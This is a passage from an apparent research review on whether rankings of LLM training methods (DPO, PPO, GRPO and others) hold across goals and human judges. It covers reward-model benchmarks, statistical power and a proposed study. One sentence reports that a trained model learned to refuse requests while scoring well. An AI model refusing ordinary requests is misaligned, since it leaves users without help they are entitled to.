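Different groups of people also rank models differently. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the US and UK talk to 28 anonymous models, two at a time. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. If these differences follow a bell curve, the Spearman correlation between an age group's ranking and the overall ranking is about 0.9. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over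 55. In the same age groups in the UK, it came second and tenth.

The order also depended on what people were asked to judge. Grok 3 came second for task performance but eighth for communication style. The 28 models came from many developers and varied widely in quality. Different methods applied to a single starting model usually produce models much closer in quality, so groups of people would probably agree less about the order of the methods.

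### Exact scores as predictors of human votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether exact scores can predict the votes of real users after training, though it compared reward models instead of algorithms. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each scored every answer. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one in a training pair, and the answer at a randomly chosen rank became the rejected one. The team then trained nine copies of Llama with DPO and collected 12,190 votes on them through Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models.

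They also tested how well each reward model predicted 16,038 earlier human votes. They then tested how well it told correct answers from incorrect ones in general knowledge, maths, science, programming and following precise instructions, where a program can check the answer.

Accuracy on the human votes best predicted the trained models' standing, with a correlation of 0.77. Average accuracy on the checkable answers had a rank correlation of about 0.44, by the published figures. This was 0.81 for maths alone and about zero for precise instructions, although the best of five subjects will look good partly by luck.

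Nine reward models are too few to settle which kind of test predicts better. The 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, which includes 0.44. The trained models' Arena scores also spanned only 44 points, so users would choose the best over the worst about 56% of the time. Each score had a margin of error of about ten points, and the four lowest-scoring models were within four points of each other, so their order means little.

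A reward model's accuracy in ranking 20 existing chatbots was almost unrelated to the results of training with it. Its accuracy on individual pairs of answers mattered more. This suggests that an LLM judge's ability to rank finished models as people do, which researchers often cite in its defense, is weak evidence of its value as a source of reward.

Whether an inexpensive test is useful can also depend on the training method. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored 113 reward models on a new benchmark and used each to choose the best of 16 answers on seven tasks, most of them with checkable answers. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the results. When they used 17 of the reward models to train models with PPO, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to similar performance. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different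 line of models than the model being trained. A researcher who had checked the benchmark only against best-of-16 results would have overestimated how well it predicts PPO results.

### Methods, prompts and training runs

Many published comparisons, like the three-method test of Pairwise Cringe, are too small to show whether a ranking transfers. The table shows the minimum Spearman correlation needed for significance at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

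| Number of methods | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | Impossible to reach |
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 0.47 |

For six methods, a correlation of 0.89 allows the two rankings to differ by at most two separate swaps of neighbours. Only 12 of the 720 possible orders are that close to a given ranking. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compared only five models and found a correlation of 0.60 between its judge's ranking and its human raters' ranking. Unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, 28% of the time.

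Comparing two win rates near 50% takes

prompts per method = 0.5 × (1.96 / gap)²

For a gap of two points, or 0.02, this gives about 4,800 prompts, six times as many as AlpacaFarm used. Even then, the test would detect a true gap of two points only half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 9,800 prompts per method.

Testing methods directly against each other takes fewer comparisons than testing each against a fixed reference model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 2,400 direct comparisons between two methods are as informative as 9,600 comparisons with the reference, 4,800 for each method. With six methods, about 12,000 direct comparisons spread evenly over the 15 pairs are as informative as 28,800 comparisons with the reference.

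More prompts do nothing about variation between training runs. If s is the standard deviation between runs in percentage points, r the number of runs per method and n the total number of prompts judged per method, then

(standard error of the gap)² = 2 × (s²/r + 2500/n)

The spread between seeds in the OXRL study was about two points. With s at 2, detecting a two-point gap would take eight runs of each method, even with unlimited judgements. A five-point gap is a more practical target, since five runs and about 3,150 prompts per method would detect it four times in five.

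### A study that could settle the dispute

None of the experiments described so far combines the same starting model, equal tuning, several seeds, exact and fuzzy goals, and human judges. A study that did could start by comparing eight methods: SFT on preferred answers, reward conditioning, expert iteration, best-of-n, offline DPO, online DPO, PPO and GRPO. These methods differ enough for some large gaps to appear, and with eight of them a correlation of 0.74 would be significant.

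The study needs at least two goals of each kind. Low repetition and checkable maths would serve as the exact goals, and summaries and general chat as the fuzzy ones. A second fuzzy goal is needed to measure how well rankings agree between fuzzy goals, as a baseline for how well rankings on exact goals agree with them. Running maths twice would also help, once with the verifier as the reward and once with a reward model trained on the verifier's labels. If the ranking of algorithms changed between the two, errors in the reward model would be the likely cause, since the goal and the final measurement would be the same.

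Each method would get the same tuning budget on every goal, and the tuning would cover a wide range of β values. The researchers would choose the settings on separate prompts and fix them before training the five final runs. On the fuzzy goals, a small sample of human comparisons should guide this choice, because tuning with an LLM judge would favour settings that match the judge's own preferences.

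People would then compare the finished models' answers without knowing which method produced them. Collecting one judgement on each of many prompts gives more information about the methods than collecting several on each of a few. The researchers should still repeat and reword the question on a small subset of prompts to check how stable the preferences are. LLM judges could score the same pairs, which would show whether later studies can do without people. Somebody should also read a sample of the outputs, since Liu and colleagues discovered only by reading their model's outputs that it had learned to refuse requests, despite its excellent scores.

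The analysis would compare three kinds of agreement: between repeated runs on the same goal, between the two fuzzy goals, and between an exact goal and a fuzzy one. The researchers should publish their predictions before collecting any votes, because it is easy to explain a reversal afterwards. The three views predict different results:

| View | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
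| Exact tests predict the order | Exact goals predict chat about as well as summaries do | Large gaps on exact goals reverse on chat more often than large gaps on summaries do |
| The order depends on the objective | Pairs named in advance change places, such as PPO and reward conditioning | The named pairs keep their order on all four goals |
| There is rarely a stable order | Repeated runs on one goal disagree almost as much as different goals do | Repeated runs give the same order |

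The study would be expensive but feasible. Running eight methods five times in each of the five training set-ups would take 200 final runs. Trying 27 settings for each method and set-up would add 1,080, for a total of 1,280, well below the 3,500 runs of the Google benchmark. The two fuzzy goals would need about 50,000 human judgements if each method were compared with a fixed reference model. These would cost about $15,000 at AlpacaFarm's prices, or $50,000 at a dollar each. Longer conversations would cost more. Petrova and colleagues paid £9 an hour for sessions of about 15 minutes, and 50,000 sessions at that rate would cost about £113,000.

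Checking only the largest differences would be much cheaper. The evidence that online training beats offline training on chat comes almost entirely from LLM judges. If people preferred the online model's answers 60% of the time, about 200 direct comparisons would have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. At a dollar per comparison, repeating the test on five separately trained pairs of models would cost about $1,000.
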